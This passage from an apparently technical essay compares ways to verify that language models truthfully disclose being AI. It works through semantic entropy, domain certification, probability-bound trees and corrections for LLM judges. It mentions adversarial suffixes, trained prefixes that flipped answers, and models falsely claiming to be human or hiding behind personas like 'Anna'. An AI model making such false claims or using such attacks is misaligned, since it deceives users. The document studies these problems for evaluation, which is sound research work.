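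Sets of permitted token edits also contain only real strings. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses randomised smoothing to certify that a system still detects harmful prompts after someone changes some tokens or adds a suffix. It used a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs. This set of edits would be a poor choice of X for a disclosure claim, because changing one word turns "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a doctor?"

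Like a cube around a sentence embedding, a ball around a prompt's token embeddings consists almost entirely of vectors that no text produces. A small ball typically contains only the original prompt, and no ball of any size contains a paraphrase with a different number of tokens.

Sampling such a set may also miss its worst members. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), prefixes made of trained vectors changed three models' answers to logic questions. Random prefixes of the same size did not account for the effect.

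### Answers that entail each other

For the output side, one can group answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They sample ten answers to a question and have GPT-3.5 judge, with the question in view, whether one answer entails another. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

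SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

Suppose the model says it is an AI in six of ten answers, says it is human in three and is evasive in one. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90, using natural logarithms. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, semantic entropy ranked the correct one as more certain 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wordings did so 69% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

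Low entropy doesn't make an answer acceptable, since a model that always claims to be human has an entropy of 0. The researchers say the method can't detect consistent errors. To define an output set by entailment, one has to fix a reference answer r and let Y(p) contain every answer that entails r and is entailed by it.

If the reference is "I am an AI", this set excludes "I'm an AI model made by a software company". The longer answer entails the reference, but the reference doesn't entail that a company made the model. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which their method separated answers that gave a launch year from answers that gave the full date. Requiring only that the answer entail the reference would admit the longer answer, but it would also admit "I'm an AI, and a nurse checks everything I write" when there is no nurse.

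The grouping also relies on transitivity. The algorithm compares a new answer with just one member of each group, so if meanings match only approximately, the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

### A permitted subject

A developer may care less about exact meaning than about keeping a chatbot on its subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit how likely a model is to give any particular forbidden answer. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model G that has learned only from texts on the permitted subject. The large model L proposes an answer y of N tokens to prompt x, and the system returns it only if

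L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k sets the strictness. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. One attempt returns a given y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), because y fails the test whenever L gives it a higher probability. Over T attempts,

P(the system answers y) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks. X is therefore the set of all strings, and paraphrase doesn't need to be defined for inputs. If G gives each token of a five-token answer a probability of 0.001, k is 3 and T is 1, the bound is 0.008⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

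In the medical experiment, L was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and G had 184 million parameters. The forbidden answers came from a general question-answering dataset. A bound of 10⁻⁵ on each made the system reject 15% of good medical answers. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at that bound and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately. For example, Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a chatbot with ten requests per second and a tolerance of one forbidden answer per year. At about 315 million requests a year, this bound allows any single forbidden answer about 0.3 times a year. For a list of 1,000 forbidden answers, it allows up to about 315 a year in total. Off-topic answers that aren't on the list may have looser bounds.

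This kind of set is unsuitable for truthfulness. "I am an AI" and "I am not an AI" concern the same subject, and Emde and colleagues expect that the guide usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide also doesn't receive the question, so it can't be used to determine whether "No" is truthful. A guide trained only on medical text might also assign "I'm an AI model" such a low probability that the system suppresses an honest disclosure.

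### Following every likely answer

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer, one prompt at a time. The method builds a tree whose branches are possible next tokens and repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished answer. A fixed program, the oracle, accepts or rejects each finished answer. At any point, the probability of an acceptable answer is at least the total probability of the answers accepted so far, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those rejected.

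Suppose the program has found truthful answers to "Are you a robot?" with a total probability of 0.55 and false ones with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.30 belongs to answers that are unfinished or unchecked. The model then tells the truth with a probability between 0.55 and 0.85, so it certainly fails a requirement of 0.9. These bounds need no confidence level because the program calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

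Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they drew 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to elicit bad behaviour. These are the results for toxicity, with 0.9 as the required probability of a harmless answer:

| Model | Requirement proved | Violation proved | Undecided | Average bounds on a harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
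| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 | 68.4% to 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 | 3.1% to 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 262 | 38 | 0.4% to 39.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 | 93 | 133 | 56.6% to 78.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 | 2.2% to 23.7% |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Because the prompts were drawn at random, the counts also give bounds for the whole distribution. For Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at least 14% of such prompts violate the requirement. The same calculation for the 142 successes gives a lower bound of about 42% on the share that satisfy it.

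The method is better at proving failure than at proving a high success rate. For Qwen3-4B, an average of 22 percentage points of probability remained unresolved, spread over many unlikely answers. That is too much to prove the 99% success rate a disclosure rule might require. Answers in this test had at most 32 tokens, and the number of branches grows with length. The guarantee covers only sampling from the model's unaltered distribution, so a chatbot that uses a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, needs a separate calculation.

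Ordinary sampling can support a claim of a high success rate, but only with a stated confidence. If 300 sampled answers to one prompt are all clean, the prompt's failure rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of 3/n. Claiming the same bound for all 262 prompts in the list described earlier, with 95% confidence overall, requires about 850 clean answers per prompt, or 223,000 in total.

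Sampling is also better at proving violations than the paper's comparison suggests. Wadhwa and colleagues report proving up to 7.6 times as many violations as a sampling verifier, but that verifier adds up only the probabilities of the distinct answers it has drawn. A standard statistical test would need very few answers to show that the worst models fail. If toxic answers had a probability of 10%, five or more would appear in ten attempts only 0.16% of the time.

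*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches a similar tree but steers the search towards harmful answers. Its method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, which can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The method also requires that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows.

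A ban on claiming to be human can meet this condition if a later retraction doesn't excuse the claim. A duty to disclose can't meet it, because the next sentence may still contain the disclosure. Wadhwa and colleagues' method can handle both rules because it normally evaluates finished answers and checks unfinished ones only to save time.

How meaningful the bounds are depends on how accurately the oracle judges outputs. An oracle that searches for the words "I am an AI" accepts "My colleagues joke that I am an AI, but I'm human" and rejects "Yes, I'm a computer program". It also can't detect forbidden advice that follows the disclosure, like the advice that followed medical disclaimers in the experiment by Casadio and colleagues.

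### A judge model's verdict

A second language model can act as a judge that reads the question and the whole answer, so it can recognise both the joke and the unusual wording. Y(p) is then the set of answers the judge accepts. But the judge might accept "I'm Anna, your virtual colleague" as a disclosure, although many users would take Anna for a person working from home. It might also dismiss "Silicon, I'm afraid" as a joke and reject it.

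*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the effect of such errors on a measured rate. Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, q₁ the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. Then

share accepted by the judge = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. With this judge, a model that always lies scores 30% and one that never lies scores 90%. Solving the equation for θ corrects the bias:

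θ = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

An accepted share of 81% therefore means that 85% of the answers are acceptable.

For a strict requirement, even a good judge causes trouble. Suppose that δ is 1%, q₁ is 0.98 and q₀ is 0.9. The judge rejects 2% of a perfect model's answers, so the perfect model appears to fail. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) solves this by comparing the judged failure rate with a corrected threshold. Here, a model that truly fails 1% of the time has a judged failure rate of

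0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.88%.

The test has to distinguish a rate of 2.88% from one of 2%. With a 5% risk of passing a model at the limit, the test needs about 2,000 answers for a perfect model to have an 80% chance of passing. With a perfect judge, 300 answers would be enough for a perfect model to pass every time.

The judge's error rates also have to be known very precisely. If q₁ is 0.99 but the test assumes 0.98, a model that fails 2.1% of the time has a judged failure rate of 2.88%, and the test treats it as failing 1% of the time.

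People can measure the error rates by labelling some answers themselves. If a judge catches all of 100 known lies, q₀ is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence. But developers often try several instructions for the judge and keep the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the permitted risk of error among all the candidate instructions. With 20 candidates, catching all 100 lies shows only that q₀ is at least 0.94.

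These corrections assume that the judge catches this model's false answers as often as it catches the labelled ones. If the model's only false answer is "I'm Anna, your virtual colleague" and the judge always accepts it, q₀ is 0 for this model, and more samples will not reveal the problem. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* examines how its estimated rates change under different assumptions about the judge's errors, which is more informative than a single corrected figure.

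### The embedding gap on both sides

The specification's input and output sets approximate the true paraphrases of a question and its acceptable answers, which nobody can write down exactly. A ball around token embeddings has both the mathematical and the linguistic embedding gap. The output sets above consist of strings, so they have only the linguistic one, a mismatch in meaning. That mismatch would be severe if Y were a region of sentence embeddings around "I am an AI", because encoders often place a sentence's negation very close to the sentence itself.

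Enlarging the input set X makes the claim harder to prove, just as enlarging the region does for a classifier. Enlarging the output set Y makes it easier, and if Y contains every string, every model satisfies the claim with δ = 0.

Suppose that a share c of users' questions about identity lies in X, and that for every prompt in X the model gives an untruthful answer that Y accepts with a probability of at most η. If the specification holds, then

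P(a user gets a truthful answer) ≥ c(1 − δ − η).

A perfect proof with a deterministic judge can make δ certain, but η still depends on the judge's mistakes. The 100,000-string grammar of Gros and colleagues recognised 47.6% of the new questions people invented. If a model satisfied the specification for all of those strings with δ = 0.01, and η were 0.02, the guarantee for the invented questions would be 0.476 × 0.97, or about 46%.
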